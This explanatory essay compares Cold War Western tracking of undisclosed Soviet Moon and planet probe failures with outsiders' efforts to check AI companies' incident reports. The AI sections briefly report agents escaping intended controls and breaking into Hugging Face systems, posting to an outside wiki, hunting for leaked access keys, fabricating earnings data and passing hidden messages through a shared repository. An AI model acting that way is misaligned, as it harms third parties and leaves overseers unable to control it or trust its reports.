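# Estimating Undisclosed Failures from Outside: Western Tracking of Soviet Launches and the Checking of AI Incident Reports

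## Soviet launch announcements and AI incident reports

Between 1958 and 1976 the Soviet Union launched several dozen robotic probes at the Moon, and more at Venus and Mars. It announced the probes that got away from Earth and hid or disguised most of the others. Radar operators, radio listeners and analysts in the West noticed many of these launches anyway and compiled an unofficial failure record, a list of the programme's failures. Soviet archives have since opened and memoirs have appeared, so historians can compare that list with what happened.

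Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now pose a similar problem, because they hold the records of what their systems do and largely choose what to publish. On 5 September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its AI systems wrote to outside websites. Researchers had published their own reconstruction the day before, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell how many such episodes remain unreported. Historians now largely know how many Soviet launch failures went unreported, so the Soviet launches are a fair test of how much an outside count can find.

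### Stages, parking orbits and launch windows

A space rocket is a stack of smaller rockets, or stages. The bottom stage lifts the stack off the pad, burns its fuel and drops away, and the next fires with less weight to push. For the first decade, the Soviet Moon rockets were R-7 intercontinental missiles with extra stages on top. How far a flight got depended largely on which stage failed. The first and third Moon probes, launched in September and December 1958, did not reach orbit. Vibration in the boosters tore the first rocket apart 93 seconds after lift-off. On the third, a pump seal failed and the main engine cut out after about 245 seconds, as NASA's *Beyond Earth* (2018) recounts.

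The early Moon probes flew directly from the ground to the Moon's neighbourhood, which the reference site Orbital Focus calls direct ascent. For later probes, the lower stages carried the probe and its last stage into a parking orbit, a low orbit around the Earth, and the last stage then fired to send the probe onward. In *Deep Space Chronicle*, the historian Asif Siddiqi (2002) dates the first Soviet use of this method to a Venus launch on 4 February 1961. A transformer that fed the last stage's guidance system failed, apparently because its designers had not built it to work in a vacuum, and the engine never fired. The probe circled the Earth until 26 February. LePage writes in *If at first you don’t succeed… (part 2)* that on another Venus attempt, in the summer of 1962, the last engine ran for 45 of its planned 240 seconds. That probe fell back into the atmosphere three days later.

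The parking orbit made some failures easier to detect from abroad. A rocket that broke up after 93 seconds was gone within minutes, over Soviet territory. But when the last stage failed in parking orbit, the hardware kept passing over other countries for days or weeks. The hardware left in orbit by the February 1961 probe failure weighed almost six and a half tonnes.

A launch window is the period when the Earth and the target are positioned so that a given rocket can travel from one to the other. The Moon has a window every month, Venus roughly every nineteen months and Mars every twenty-six. In October 1960, Soviet engineers launched two Mars probes four days apart in the same window and lost both. A craft that missed its window might be given a different task. Zond 3, an interplanetary probe that was not ready in November 1964, flew past the Moon the following July as an engineering test.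 Windows depend on the motions of the planets, so no government can keep them secret. An outside observer, meaning anyone who gathers evidence without the cooperation of the party observed, therefore knew roughly when to watch for launches.

### Luna, Cosmos or no name

TASS, the Soviet state news agency, announced launches after they had happened, and the name it gave a spacecraft depended on how far the spacecraft had got. A probe on its way to the Moon received a Luna number. One stuck in Earth orbit usually received a Cosmos (or Kosmos) number or, before November 1963, no name at all. If a probe never reached orbit, TASS published nothing. Six launches of the E-6 Moon lander show the practice before and after the 1963 change. The details come from Anatoly Zak's mission list at RussianSpaceWeb.

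| Launch date | What happened | Announced name |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January 1963 | Stuck in low Earth orbit | None |
| 3 February 1963 | Failed to reach orbit | None |
| 2 April 1963 | Missed the Moon by 8,500 km | Luna 4 |
| 12 March 1965 | Stuck in low Earth orbit | Cosmos 60 |
| 10 April 1965 | Failed to reach orbit | None |
| 9 May 1965 | Crashed into the Moon | Luna 5 |

A Luna number meant that a probe had left Earth for the Moon, not that its mission had succeeded. Every probe from Luna 4 to Luna 8 either missed the Moon or crashed into it, and Luna 9 made the first soft landing in early 1966. The Soviet press originally called the first three probes to leave Earth the "Cosmic Rocket", the "Second Cosmic Rocket" and the "Automatic Interplanetary Station". They became Luna 1, 2 and 3 only in 1963, according to Siddiqi.

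The Soviet authorities announced at least one stranded probe, the Venus probe of February 1961, although NASA's chronicle records them as admitting nothing about such probes between 1960 and 1963. The announcement gave the probe's weight and called it a "Heavy Satellite", a name that did not mention Venus.

The Cosmos series began in March 1962, ostensibly for research on the upper atmosphere. Declassified documents in The Space Review's *Lies, damned lies, and cover stories* show that officials had chosen the name in October 1961 and saw at once that it could also cover a secret photo-reconnaissance satellite. They later used it for failed probes too, after they could no longer keep such failures quiet. American radars had tracked several stranded craft, the *New York Times* had reported them as failed Soviet missions, and Moscow was under pressure to register its launches with the United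 Nations. The first deep-space probe to carry the Cosmos name was Cosmos 21, launched on 11 November 1963.

It is hard to say which of those pressures counted most, but the Soviet government changed its practice only for the failures that foreign radar could detect. Until the late 1980s, it still did not acknowledge launches that fell short of orbit.

A typical Cosmos announcement contained the launch date, the initial orbit and a statement that everything on board was working normally. Anyone with a radar could check the date and the orbit. In 1965 officials considered a second cover name, Zarya, and proposed assigning identical military satellites to the two series at random. They dropped the idea. No document records why, but The Space Review suggests they had realised that the Americans could work out a satellite's purpose from its orbit, whatever its name.

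The United States also had probes stranded in low Earth orbit. Upper-stage failures left Ranger 1 and Ranger 2 there in 1961, and both kept their names. Western observers supplied names for Soviet probes that Moscow had not named. They called the Venus probe of 1962 "Sputnik 19" and one of the lost Mars probes of 1960 "Mars 1960A". Such names are still in use, although NASA's chronicle rejects them because the Soviets never used them.

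Much of the secrecy was military in origin. Siddiqi (2011) notes in *Cosmic Contradictions* that OKB-1, the design bureau behind the early probes, mainly built missiles at the time. The rest of the secrecy came from officials' desire to make each success look inevitable, which meant concealing failures. General Nikolai Kamanin, who ran cosmonaut training, wrote in his diary in 1969 that "we cannot tell the truth openly about our failures and mistakes". The journalist Yaroslav Golovanov joked that secrecy was first meant to prevent others from overtaking the Soviet Union, and later to hide the fact that they had done so.

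Censors had personal reasons for caution. Yuri Mozzhorin, who drafted the TASS texts, nearly lost his post in 1967 for clearing a newspaper article that mentioned military officers running the launch facilities. His group feared punishment for revealing too much, so it usually withheld even harmless material.

### Developers, agents and logs

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at the leading edge of the field. California's law defines the term precisely as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than a set amount of computing power. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* defines a *large* frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The most relevant companies here are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

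An AI agent is a model with access to tools such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. It works through a task in many steps, often without a person approving each one. Its log records the instructions it received, the text it produced, the commands it ran and their results. The log is roughly equivalent to telemetry, the measurements a rocket radios to the ground. Anyone with a suitable aerial can pick up telemetry, but a log normally passes between computers under the company's control.

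Even the company that develops a model may not learn everything from its chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes out in ordinary language as it works. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, in tests of its Astra model, found that this reasoning had become substantially less informative about possible misbehaviour.

Internal use means running a model inside the company that made it, including tests before release. California law separately defines "deploy" as making a model available to third parties. The definition, which Counsel Stack reproduces, excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, so a contractor can test a model for months before it counts as deployed.

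From here on, an incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, or escapes its developer's intended limits in a way that could cause harm. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that models under evaluation had escaped their intended controls and broken into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An incident report is the developer's own account of such an event, given to an authority or to the public. Reports given to an authority may not reach the public. In California, reports to the state's emergency office are exempt from the public records law, according to the bill digest at CalMatters.

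OpenAI published a batch of such accounts on 16 September 2026, covering six incidents dating back to October 2025. In one, described in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), a model searched public code for other people's leaked access keys, then made up earnings data when it could not get the real figures.

A company may have legitimate reasons to say nothing about an incident. An early account can expose a security hole before anyone has fixed it, or identify a third party that is still investigating. OpenAI warned in September that security, legal and responsible-disclosure duties could delay details. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* also lets developers redact parts of the safety documents that California requires them to publish, on grounds that include trade secrets and national security. Soviet censors also withheld information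 on national security grounds. Commercial motives are harder to prove, but a company that sells agents to businesses has little to gain from stories about agents that disobey.

A company may fail to disclose an incident without having decided to conceal it. OpenAI said it had considered the website episode similar to misalignment (behaviour at odds with what a developer or user intended) that it had already described in public. It added that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting such events, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. That may well be true, but it leaves the company to judge whether an event is new enough to mention. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune that existing US transparency laws would not cover these events.

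The timing of disclosure is also a choice. In late July 2026, the security firm Irregular told four AI companies that their models had breached systems during its tests. The companies disclosed this separately, with Google last. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the sequence. OpenAI has since promised to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve, but it set no such limit for complex ones. Any employee may flag a case, and staff who are overruled can take it to senior leadership. Mozzhorin's group had no such scheme, though OpenAI's is voluntary.

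### Did it fail, what was it, and out of how many?

People who try to count hidden failures are asking three things, and evidence that settles one of them may be useless for the others.

A large object in low orbit at the opening of a launch window for Venus, with no announcement from Moscow, was a strong sign of a failure. Roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German programmers' wiki that had seen about 20 edits in the previous decade, were also a strong sign of one.

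Attribution, which means deciding what an event was and who was responsible for it, can remain unsettled for decades. The Space Review calls Cosmos 21 a failed lunar flyby, while NASA's chronicle describes it only as a deep-space vehicle. Both accounts date from long after the Soviet collapse, and nobody doubts that the craft failed. With AI incidents, it is also hard to tell where one event ends and the next begins. Irregular, the firm that found the breaches at the four companies, regards them as a single issue, but a tally of company disclosures would show four incidents.

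A failure rate can't be calculated without the number of attempts. A reader of Soviet newspapers who followed the Luna numbers would have counted six probes from Luna 4 to Luna 9 and one soft landing. The list at RussianSpaceWeb has twelve E-6 launches up to and including Luna 9, two of them earlier than Luna 4, which halves the success rate. AI companies can cause the opposite confusion by giving a large number of incidents without the number of attempts. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. If those came from a hundred thousand agent runs, the systems are close to uncontrollable, but if they came from ten billion, incidents are rare. Agent tasks are also harder to count than launches, because one task may run for minutes or for days and may set other agents to work.

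### Traces outside the owner's control

Like the Soviet government, AI companies control their own records. What outsiders can learn therefore depends on traces, the physical or digital effects of an event that someone outside the government or company can record. The comparison is useful only if it helps predict which failures leave such traces.

Some of OpenAI's six incidents left traces outside the company, and at least one did not. In some, models uploaded files to public hosting services, which put copies on machines that OpenAI did not own. A stranger could in principle have found them, much as a radar operator came across a stranded Venus probe. In another, models in separate training runs used an internal software repository as a message board, leaving each other requests and answers. Fried and Sabin could report that incident because OpenAI chose to describe it. A Soviet rocket that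 failed in flight had already produced a great deal of heat and radio noise, whereas an AI agent can fail without any effect outside its developer's computers.

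## How radar, radio and satellites detected Soviet launches

A rocket in flight gives off heat, transmits radio signals and reflects radar. If it gets far enough, it also leaves an object in orbit. In the 1950s and 1960s the United States built systems to record each of these traces, mainly to follow Soviet missile tests. The early Soviet probes flew on versions of the same missiles, so the systems recorded many space launches too.

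Each system had a detection threshold, meaning how far an event had to progress, or how large it had to be, before the system could detect it. For most of the 1960s, American sensors could detect a probe stranded in orbit within hours but could easily miss a rocket that exploded soon after lift-off. No single type of sensor could supply everything analysts wanted to know, according to *Telemetry Intelligence (TELINT) During the Cold War* (Bernard, 2016), a history for the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign signals.

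### The radar in Turkey and its horizon

The US Air Force opened a large missile-detection radar near Diyarbakir, in eastern Turkey, on 1 June 1955. It pointed at Kapustin Yar, a missile range south of Stalingrad, and picked up its first Soviet missile two weeks later. *The Diyarbkir Radar*, a 1964 article by Zabetakis and Peterson in the CIA's internal journal, reports 508 sightings up to March of that year. Eight transmitters fed sixteen fixed beams, and the radar detected any rocket that flew through one of them.

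The strength of the echo limits the range of any radar. The standard equation is:

R⁴ = P G² λ² A / ((4π)³ S)

Here R is the greatest range, P the transmitted power, G a measure of how tightly the antenna concentrates the beam, λ the wavelength, A the target's reflecting area and S the weakest echo the receiver can detect. Because R appears to the fourth power, doubling the range requires sixteen times the transmitter power. Zabetakis and Peterson calculated a range of 2,250 nautical miles (almost 4,200 km) for one channel, assuming a million watts of power and a target of one square metre.

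The Moon and planetary probes took off from the Tyuratam launch site in Kazakhstan, now better known as Baikonur. It was over 1,300 miles (about 2,100 km) from the radar, according to *Surveillance systems* (Pesavento, 2012). The radar was more than powerful enough to detect rockets at that distance, but they started out below its horizon.

A radar beam travels in a nearly straight line while the ground curves away beneath it. At a distance *d* along the ground, the lowest usable beam is about *d*²/(2*r*) above the surface, where *r* is the Earth's radius (6,371 km). This height is about 20 km at 500 km from the radar, 80 km at 1,000 km, and 350 km at 2,100 km. The atmosphere bends the beam slightly downwards, which lowers these figures a little. A rocket that blew up 20 km above Tyuratam, about 2,100 km away, was more than 300 km too low for the radar to detect directly. A typical parking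 orbit, some 200 km up, was also below the beam at that distance, so a healthy rocket could reach orbit before it came into direct view.

In summer and early autumn, layers of air over the region sometimes trapped radio waves and carried them around the curve of the Earth, an effect called ducting. Pesavento writes that a 300-foot-wide antenna, added in 1958, made it easier to use ducting to follow rockets from Tyuratam during launch. He also describes the radar as bouncing its signals off the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper atmosphere. That seems inconsistent with its frequency of 175 to 215 megahertz, since the ionosphere normally lets such waves through. Reliance on ducting meant that coverage of the first minutes of flight depended on the weather. The Space Review's *The Moon in the crosshairs (part 4)* recounts that the first N1, a Moon rocket comparable in size to the American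 Saturn V, exploded in February 1969 before it had climbed high enough for the stations in Turkey to detect it.

When a rocket crossed the beams, the site teletyped the target's position and speed to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio and later sent photographic film. Analysts there fitted an ellipse to the object's path to determine whether it had reached orbit. If the ellipse cut the Earth's surface, the object was going to come down. A second radar, which could track a moving target, began operating at the site in 1964 and helped analysts estimate an object's size and shape. In October 1969, data from Diyarbakir put the landing of the crewed spacecraft Soyuz 7 two minutes later than TASS did.

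### Listening to telemetry

In addition to tracking a rocket's path by radar, Western analysts could learn what its engines were doing from its telemetry, the measurements it transmitted by radio. American operators at Sinop, on Turkey's Black Sea coast, first recorded Soviet missile telemetry on 20 June 1956, according to *The Foreign Missile and Space Telemetry Collection Story* (Bernard, 2004). These signals travel in nearly straight lines, so the listening posts, like the radars, had trouble receiving them from rockets below the horizon.

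Bernard gives only two intercepts of space vehicles in 1957, one in 1958 and three in 1959. In 1958, three Soviet Moon rockets failed on the way up and Sputnik 3 reached orbit, so the listeners must have missed most of that year's space launches or logged some of them as missile tests. Space launches would have been easy to mistake for missile tests when the lower stages were the same.

Sites closer to the launch pads could pick up a rocket much earlier in its flight. The CIA began to collect telemetry from Tyuratam at a site in northern Iran in 1959, and in 1964 it set up another in the north-east of the country. The coordinates in The Space Review's *Stealing secrets from the ether* place the second site about 1,000 km from the pads. At that distance the horizon hides roughly the first 80 km of altitude, compared with 350 km at Diyarbakir. Aircraft could do even better, and in 1959 a U-2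 spy plane flying along the Soviet-Iranian border recorded telemetry from the first stage of an intercontinental missile.

Aircraft could not stay up permanently, so their operators needed to know when a launch was coming. Intercepted Soviet communications often gave that warning, and in 1964 the Defense Department set up a joint centre to alert every sensor before a launch. Reporting also got faster. In 1958 field stations apparently had three hours to send a first report on a launch from Tyuratam, but by 1965 the NSA was receiving Soviet tracking data almost in real time.

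The recordings arrived without labels. A rocket transmitted dozens of measurements at once, and outsiders had neither a key to the channels nor the scale of each reading. Brandwein, in *Telemetry Analysis*, explains how CIA analysts began with acceleration. Suppose that an engine pushes with a constant force F and burns *m* kilograms of propellant a second, in a rocket that weighs M kilograms at the start. After *t* seconds the acceleration is F/(M − *mt*), which can be rearranged as:

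a (K₁ − t) = K₂, where K₁ = M/m and K₂ = F/m

The acceleration therefore rises more and more steeply as the tanks empty, then drops when the engine stops. Analysts searched the unlabelled channels for that curve. If another channel wobbled slightly at the same moments, it was probably the pressure in the combustion chamber. Once analysts had identified both channels, they could recognise an early engine shutdown because both readings would drop well before the usual time.

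By the mid-1960s the CIA was reporting such failures to the White House. David (2016), in *Soviet Missile and Space Programs in the President's Daily Brief*, reproduces CIA entries on a Moon probe that never reached its parking orbit and on a probable test of a planetary probe that also fell short. Moscow had announced neither. David does not link either entry to a particular sensor, and the briefs often omitted the source.

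Analysts could misread even good recordings. The SS-6, as Americans called the R-7, flew so often that some launches coincided with the rare atmospheric conditions that allowed telemetry to be picked up from the pad. Wonus, in *The Case of the SS-6*, writes that recordings of the missile version ran from well before lift-off until impact. But analysts assumed that the two propellant tanks in the central stage had the same diameter, because an American designer would have made them that way. As a result, they calculated the wrong mixture and the wrong fuel from the falling liquid levels. They discovered the error when the Soviets exhibited the rocket at the Paris Air Show in 1967 and the lower tank was narrower. Telling whether an engine had stopped early required fewer assumptions than working out its fuel, so this mistake does not cast much doubt on the failures that analysts reported.

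According to the National Security Archive (2020), a research institute in Washington, early Soviet telemetry was unencrypted, which also helped the listeners, but most countries apparently encrypt theirs today. An outsider can still detect an encrypted signal but cannot use it to reconstruct what went wrong.

### Luna 20 on the pad

Luna 20, which brought soil back from the Moon in February 1972, shows how much the NSA could collect by then. Pesavento (2012), in *Monitoring the Soviet space program*, describes the agency's timeline of the launch. It begins about three minutes before lift-off, when a timer on the rocket started. Later entries mark the start of the ignition sequence, the first rise in fuel-line pressure, half thrust, and full thrust and lift-off. After the first stage shut down, analysts logged another 27 steps, ending when the fourth stage shut down and released the probe.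 They timed each step to hundredths of a second. If the rocket had failed, they would have known the last step it completed.

Pesavento does not identify the receiver that picked up these signals. Brandwein wrote in 1964 that ground stations received telemetry from the pad only rarely, through ducting, so a satellite seems the more likely source for such a complete record. The first American satellites for intercepting telemetry, launched from October 1963, flew in low orbits and spent too little time over their targets to collect much. From about 1970, the CIA had satellites in very high orbits that could receive signals nearly all the time, including from rockets still on the pad.

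Soviet engineers often rehearsed a Moon mission's steps electronically on the pad a week or two before launch. The Luna 20 rehearsal, on 2 February 1972, went as far as the separation of the fourth stage. (Pesavento gives the year as 1971, evidently a slip, since the launch followed twelve days later.) NSA analysts could tell a rehearsal from a flight. Pesavento doesn't explain how, but a stationary rocket's signal should have been recognizable because it lacked the frequency shift caused by motion. A listener who mistook the rehearsal for a launch would have recorded a probe that separated from its rocket and then vanished, and would have counted a failure that never happened.

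### The catalogue of objects in orbit

American radars and telescopes recorded stranded probes and other objects as they passed overhead, and analysts worked out their orbital elements, the numbers that describe an orbit's size, shape and tilt. The US Navy began tracking satellites with a radar "fence" in 1957, which became fully operational in 1961. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about ninety minutes while the Earth turns beneath it, so most Soviet satellites passed over the United States several times a day. With accurate elements, an analyst could trace the orbit backwards to estimate where and when the object was launched.

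To be catalogued, an object therefore had to reach orbit and stay there long enough to pass over a working sensor. Launching from a secret site or in bad weather did not keep it out of the catalogue. The catalogue could not include a rocket that fell back before completing an orbit, and an object's orbit alone did not prove its purpose.

### Tracking ships and photographs

The Soviet Union had no worldwide network of ground stations, so it sent ships into the Atlantic, Indian and Pacific Oceans before crewed flights and before some uncrewed missions to the Moon. The ships had to leave port early, which gave American analysts days of warning. The analysts could not tell from the ships whether the flight had worked, or even whether it would take place. On 24 July 1968 the CIA told President Lyndon Johnson that several ships were leaving their stations, and that the Soviets were apparently postponing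 an uncrewed flight around the Moon. Anyone who had counted the deployment as a launch would have found no result for the mission and might well have recorded it as a failure.

The absence of ships was informative too. Late in 1968, American agencies concluded that no Soviet crew would fly around the Moon before Apollo 8, the first American flight to do so. According to David, the lack of tracking and recovery ships was apparently part of the reason. This kind of evidence would have been little help with ordinary satellites, which did not need ships.

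Reconnaissance satellites photographed the launch sites. CORONA, which covered wide areas, returned film from August 1960 to May 1972. GAMBIT satellites took more detailed pictures. The first version, from 1963, could show details as small as two feet (60 cm), and its successor, GAMBIT-3, eventually showed details smaller than four inches (10 cm). The photographs revealed new pads and buildings and, with luck, a rocket on its pad. They could show a failure only if it left marks still visible when the next satellite passed.

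Photographic satellites were also slow. CORONA dropped its film back to Earth in capsules, and technicians then had to develop and copy it. An N1 rocket exploded over its pad on 3 July 1969. A CORONA satellite photographed the damage on 3 August, and no American noticed it until mid-August. The previous CORONA mission had passed over more than a month earlier, so the photographs alone could not show which day the explosion happened. A former official recalled that seismic sensors around the Soviet Union had registered a large explosion on 3 July.

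### An N1 failure in infrared, June 1971

By the time the third N1 flew, on 26 June 1971, the United States had a satellite that could detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust. It belonged to the Defense Support Program, an early-warning system for missile attacks, and orbited nearly 36,000 km up, where the curve of the Earth did not block its view of the pads at Tyuratam. The satellite recorded the N1's whole flight, which lasted a little over two minutes, and then the fire on the ground.

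The satellite probably first detected the N1 shortly after ignition, while the rocket was still on the pad. Analysts converted the direction of the first reading into a position on the ground and identified which of the two N1 pads the rocket had used. The exhaust was so bright that it saturated the sensor after 30 seconds, so further increases in brightness no longer registered, but the satellite could still track the rocket's position.

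For about 55 seconds the rocket climbed smoothly towards the north-east. Over the next ten seconds it swung sharply to the east, and a second object appeared above and slightly behind it. Analysts thought this might be one of the upper stages. The rocket reached its peak altitude, about 17 km, at 75 seconds. At around 105 seconds many of the sensor's detectors responded again, apparently to another event. The target stopped moving at 135 seconds, some 17 km from the pad, and burned on the ground for at least another 20 seconds. At 165 seconds the satellite no longer registered any heat from it.

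A rocket that peaked at 17 km was far below the horizon of the Turkish radar, and the listening posts in Iran had little more chance of detecting it unless ducting helped. The infrared satellite recorded its course and place of impact. The satellite's data also show the rocket turning and a piece apparently coming away, but heat alone could not establish whether an engine, the guidance system or the structure had failed first. Although the satellite's job was to give immediate warning of a missile attack, the detailed account took much longer. The Air Force report that Pesavento quotes dates from November, more than four months after the launch.

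### How analysts explained the loss of Luna 18

Once a probe had left for the Moon, the horizon mattered less, because any station facing the Moon could point an antenna at the probe, but its signal was faint. In 1965 the NSA opened a large antenna in Ethiopia, code-named STONEHOUSE, to receive transmissions from deep space. A station in Turkey intercepted the commands that Soviet controllers sent from Crimea to the probes. Reports could reach the White House the same day. On 21 July 1969, during the Apollo 11 mission, the national security adviser Henry Kissinger told President Nixon that Luna 15 had failed to land that morning. Its signals had stopped just before touchdown, and it had not responded to Soviet attempts to revive it.

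The NSA's report on Luna 18 went further and proposed a cause for the probe's crash on 11 September 1971. The mission was probably to collect soil. Soviet official media usually published almost nothing after such failures, so analysts had to rely on the probe's signals and orbit. It had changed its orbit on 9 and 10 September, both times behind the Moon, where its transmissions could not reach the Earth. To reconstruct the second change, analysts compared the programmed time, 07:36, with the effect on the probe's path. A burn at 07:48 gave the best results in their calculations, and left the lowest point of the orbit 33.5 km above the surface, at the intended place and time of landing.

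During its descent, Luna 18 coasted between two engine firings, and the second came unusually early. Analysts decided that this should not have caused the crash, because the coast had still been long enough for the automatic landing system to take over. The probe hit the ground about six seconds after the second ignition, with its engine at full thrust. It was coming down in highlands, on rougher ground than the plain where Luna 16 had landed the year before, so the analysts concluded that an unexpected terrain feature was the most probable cause.

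The timing was measured, but the explanation was inferred by ruling out one alternative and noting that the ground was rough. Nobody in the United States had a picture of the ridge or slope. Even the crash site is uncertain. The NSA placed it at a latitude of 3°43′ north and Russian officials at 3°34′, a difference of about 4.5 km on the Moon. The two figures have the same digits in a different order, so somebody may have copied one wrongly. When Pesavento wrote in 2012, amateur astronomers had searched NASA photographs of the Russian position without finding the wreck.

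Planetary probes were harder to follow. For 21 years, American stations failed to intercept a radio link that the Soviets used with their deep-space craft, although analysts had become convinced that it existed. The stations first received it on 9 November 1983, from two spacecraft orbiting Venus (Richelson, 2015, *U.S. Intelligence and the Soviet Space Program*). An observer with powerful antennas could therefore know that a probe was flying and still miss much of what it transmitted.

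### Which failures each source could register

Coverage improved a great deal between 1957 and 1971, though not steadily. The United States lost its station in Pakistan by 1970, the antenna in Ethiopia in the mid-1970s and the Iranian sites after the revolution of 1979. Turkey suspended operations for three years from 1975. High-orbit satellites made up for part of the loss, and their ground station was in Australia, which was more politically stable. The dates below show when a source became able to detect a given kind of failure, though it may still have missed individual cases.

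| Where the mission failed | Sources able to register it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On the pad | Photographs, from 1960; high-orbit radio satellites, from about 1970; infrared satellites, by 1971 | Before 1970, photographs needed lasting damage and could take weeks |
| Low in flight | Aircraft near the border, from 1959; high-orbit radio satellites, from about 1970; infrared satellites, by 1971 | Ground stations depended on ducting, and aircraft on advance warning |
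| Late in ascent | Listening posts in Turkey, from the late 1950s, and Iran, from 1959; Turkish radar, more easily from 1958; high-orbit radio satellites, from about 1970 | A rocket could fail before it rose above a station's horizon |
| In Earth orbit | Navy radar fence, from 1957 and fully from 1961; Turkish tracking radar, from 1964 | An orbit did not prove the mission's purpose |
| Near the Moon | Deep-space antenna in Ethiopia, 1965 to 1975 | No signals from behind the Moon, and only indirect evidence of the terrain |

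## How the West identified and named the missing missions

In late August 1962, American trackers found a Soviet object in a low orbit that Moscow had not announced. By 5 September the CIA was describing it to President Kennedy as a failed Venus probe, and had calculated that it would have reached Venus around 7 December. The radar track did not show the object's intended target, so analysts inferred it from the date, the rocket, the orbit and the launch's resemblance to earlier Soviet flights.

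### From an orbit to a Venus probe

The launch date narrowed the possible identifications most. The first Soviet Venus attempt was on 4 February 1961. Venus and the Earth return to the same relative positions every 584 days, which they next did on 11 September 1962. Soviet engineers planned to launch between about mid-August and mid-September, according to Drew Ex Machina's *You Can’t Fail Unless You Try*. That window was one month in nineteen, so a launch unconnected with Venus had about a 5% chance of falling within it.

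The dates of a launch window depend partly on the spacecraft, because a lighter probe or a stronger rocket can leave earlier or later. NASA launched its Mariner 1 probe towards Venus on 22 July 1962, weeks before the Soviet window opened. LePage explains that Soviet engineers had to cut their Mars window that autumn from a month to about two weeks because their probes had grown too heavy. The launch date was much weaker evidence that a mission was a Moon probe, because Moon windows came every month and an ordinary satellite could easily go up during one.

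The rocket was the next clue. Every Soviet planetary launch since October 1960 had used the 8K78, a four-stage rocket based on the R-7 missile. The fourth stage pushed the probe out of Earth orbit, so analysts who recognised the rocket could be fairly sure that its payload was meant to leave. This clue became much less useful in 1964, when the same rocket began launching Molniya communications satellites. After that, an 8K78 that failed on the way up might have been carrying either a probe or a satellite.

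The six planetary launches of 1962 also went into very similar parking orbits. The figures come from Drew Ex Machina and LePage. The tilt is the angle between the orbit and the equator.

| Launch date | Target | Parking orbit | Tilt | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 August | Venus | 174 × 248 km | 64.8° | Sputnik 19 (Western) |
| 1 September | Venus | 185 × 246 km | 64.8° | Sputnik 20 (Western) |
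| 12 September | Venus | 163 × 195 km | 64.8° | Sputnik 21 (Western) |
| 24 October | Mars | 202 × 260 km | 65.1° | Sputnik 22 (Western) |
| 1 November | Mars | 174 × 243 km | 64.9° | Mars 1 (Soviet) |
| 4 November | Mars | About 170 km | 64.8° | Sputnik 24 (Western) |

The orbit alone was weak evidence of a failed Venus probe, since the crewed Vostok capsules flew low orbits with almost the same tilt. But a Venus probe had to leave low orbit, which required its last stage to fire for about four minutes and raise its speed from roughly 7.8 to 11.4 km a second. On the first two Venus attempts of 1962, that firing was due about 61 minutes after lift-off. On 25 August the engine cut out early, and on 1 September it never started. In both cases the hardware was still in low orbit hours later, with no crew on board and no announced purpose.

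The time of day of a launch also helped identify the probe's destination. Because the Earth's rotation carries the launch site around, the launch time determines how the orbit lies in space, and therefore the directions in which a probe can leave. The first two Venus probes lifted off a week apart, at 02:18 and 02:12 GMT, as expected for probes with the same destination.

Moscow's own announcements also helped analysts identify unannounced missions. On 12 February 1961 the Soviet Union launched a probe from a parking orbit and announced that it was going to Venus. Analysts could then easily recognize later launches that followed the same pattern in a Venus window as Venus missions. The announcement of Mars 1 similarly helped them interpret the Mars launches of 1962. On 24 October, during the Cuban missile crisis, the last stage of a Mars rocket exploded in orbit, and American early-warning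 radars detected about two dozen pieces. Eight days later Moscow announced Mars 1, which had started from a similar orbit.

Missions were harder to identify without a labelled example or a planetary launch window. Cosmos 57, an uncrewed craft that failed in February 1965, puzzled analysts. They eventually used radar data and telemetry to establish that it was testing an automatic airlock for a spacewalk, according to a CIA article that Richelson describes.

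### The CIA's list of six

On 5 September 1962, Marshall Carter, the CIA's acting director, sent Kennedy a fact sheet on the planetary launches. The memorandum, *Publicity on Failure of Soviet Space Probes* (1962), covers six attempts.

| Launch date | Target | How far it got | Travel time | What Moscow had announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 October 1960 | Mars | Failed before parking orbit | About 230 days | Nothing |
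| 14 October 1960 | Mars | Failed before parking orbit | Not given | Nothing |
| 4 February 1961 | Venus | Stuck in parking orbit | About 105 days | A heavy satellite |
| 12 February 1961 | Venus | Left Earth, then lost radio contact | 97 days | A Venus probe |
| 25 August 1962 | Venus | Stuck in parking orbit | 104 days | Nothing |
| 1 September 1962 | Venus | Stuck in parking orbit | Not given | Nothing |

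It may seem odd that the CIA could put a travel time on a probe that never left. The simplest route between two planets is half of an ellipse that just touches both of their orbits. The time in days is:

T = 182.6 × √(a³), where a = (1 + r)/2

Here r is the other planet's distance from the Sun, counting the Earth's as 1. For Venus, r is 0.723 and the trip takes 146 days, and for Mars, r is 1.524 and it takes 259 days. The CIA's figures are all shorter. Real probes usually take faster routes, partly because the planets' orbits are slightly tilted to one another, and the exact time depends on the launch date and departure speed. So the analysts had probably reconstructed a particular path for each launch, although the memorandum does not include their working. Mars 1 later provided a rough check, because it left on a path that would take 230 days, the same as the CIA's estimate for the first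 Mars attempt two years before.

Carter's fact sheet also described the designers' intent for the launch of 25 August. The normal flight time for that date was 112 days, so the spacecraft would have arrived on 15 December, a day after the American probe Mariner 2 was due. The CIA thought that the designers had deliberately shortened the flight to 104 days by making the spacecraft lighter, which would have brought its arrival to a week before Mariner 2's. Analysts could calculate a path from the launch, but they could not measure whether the designers had shortened the flight "intentionally", as the fact sheet put it.

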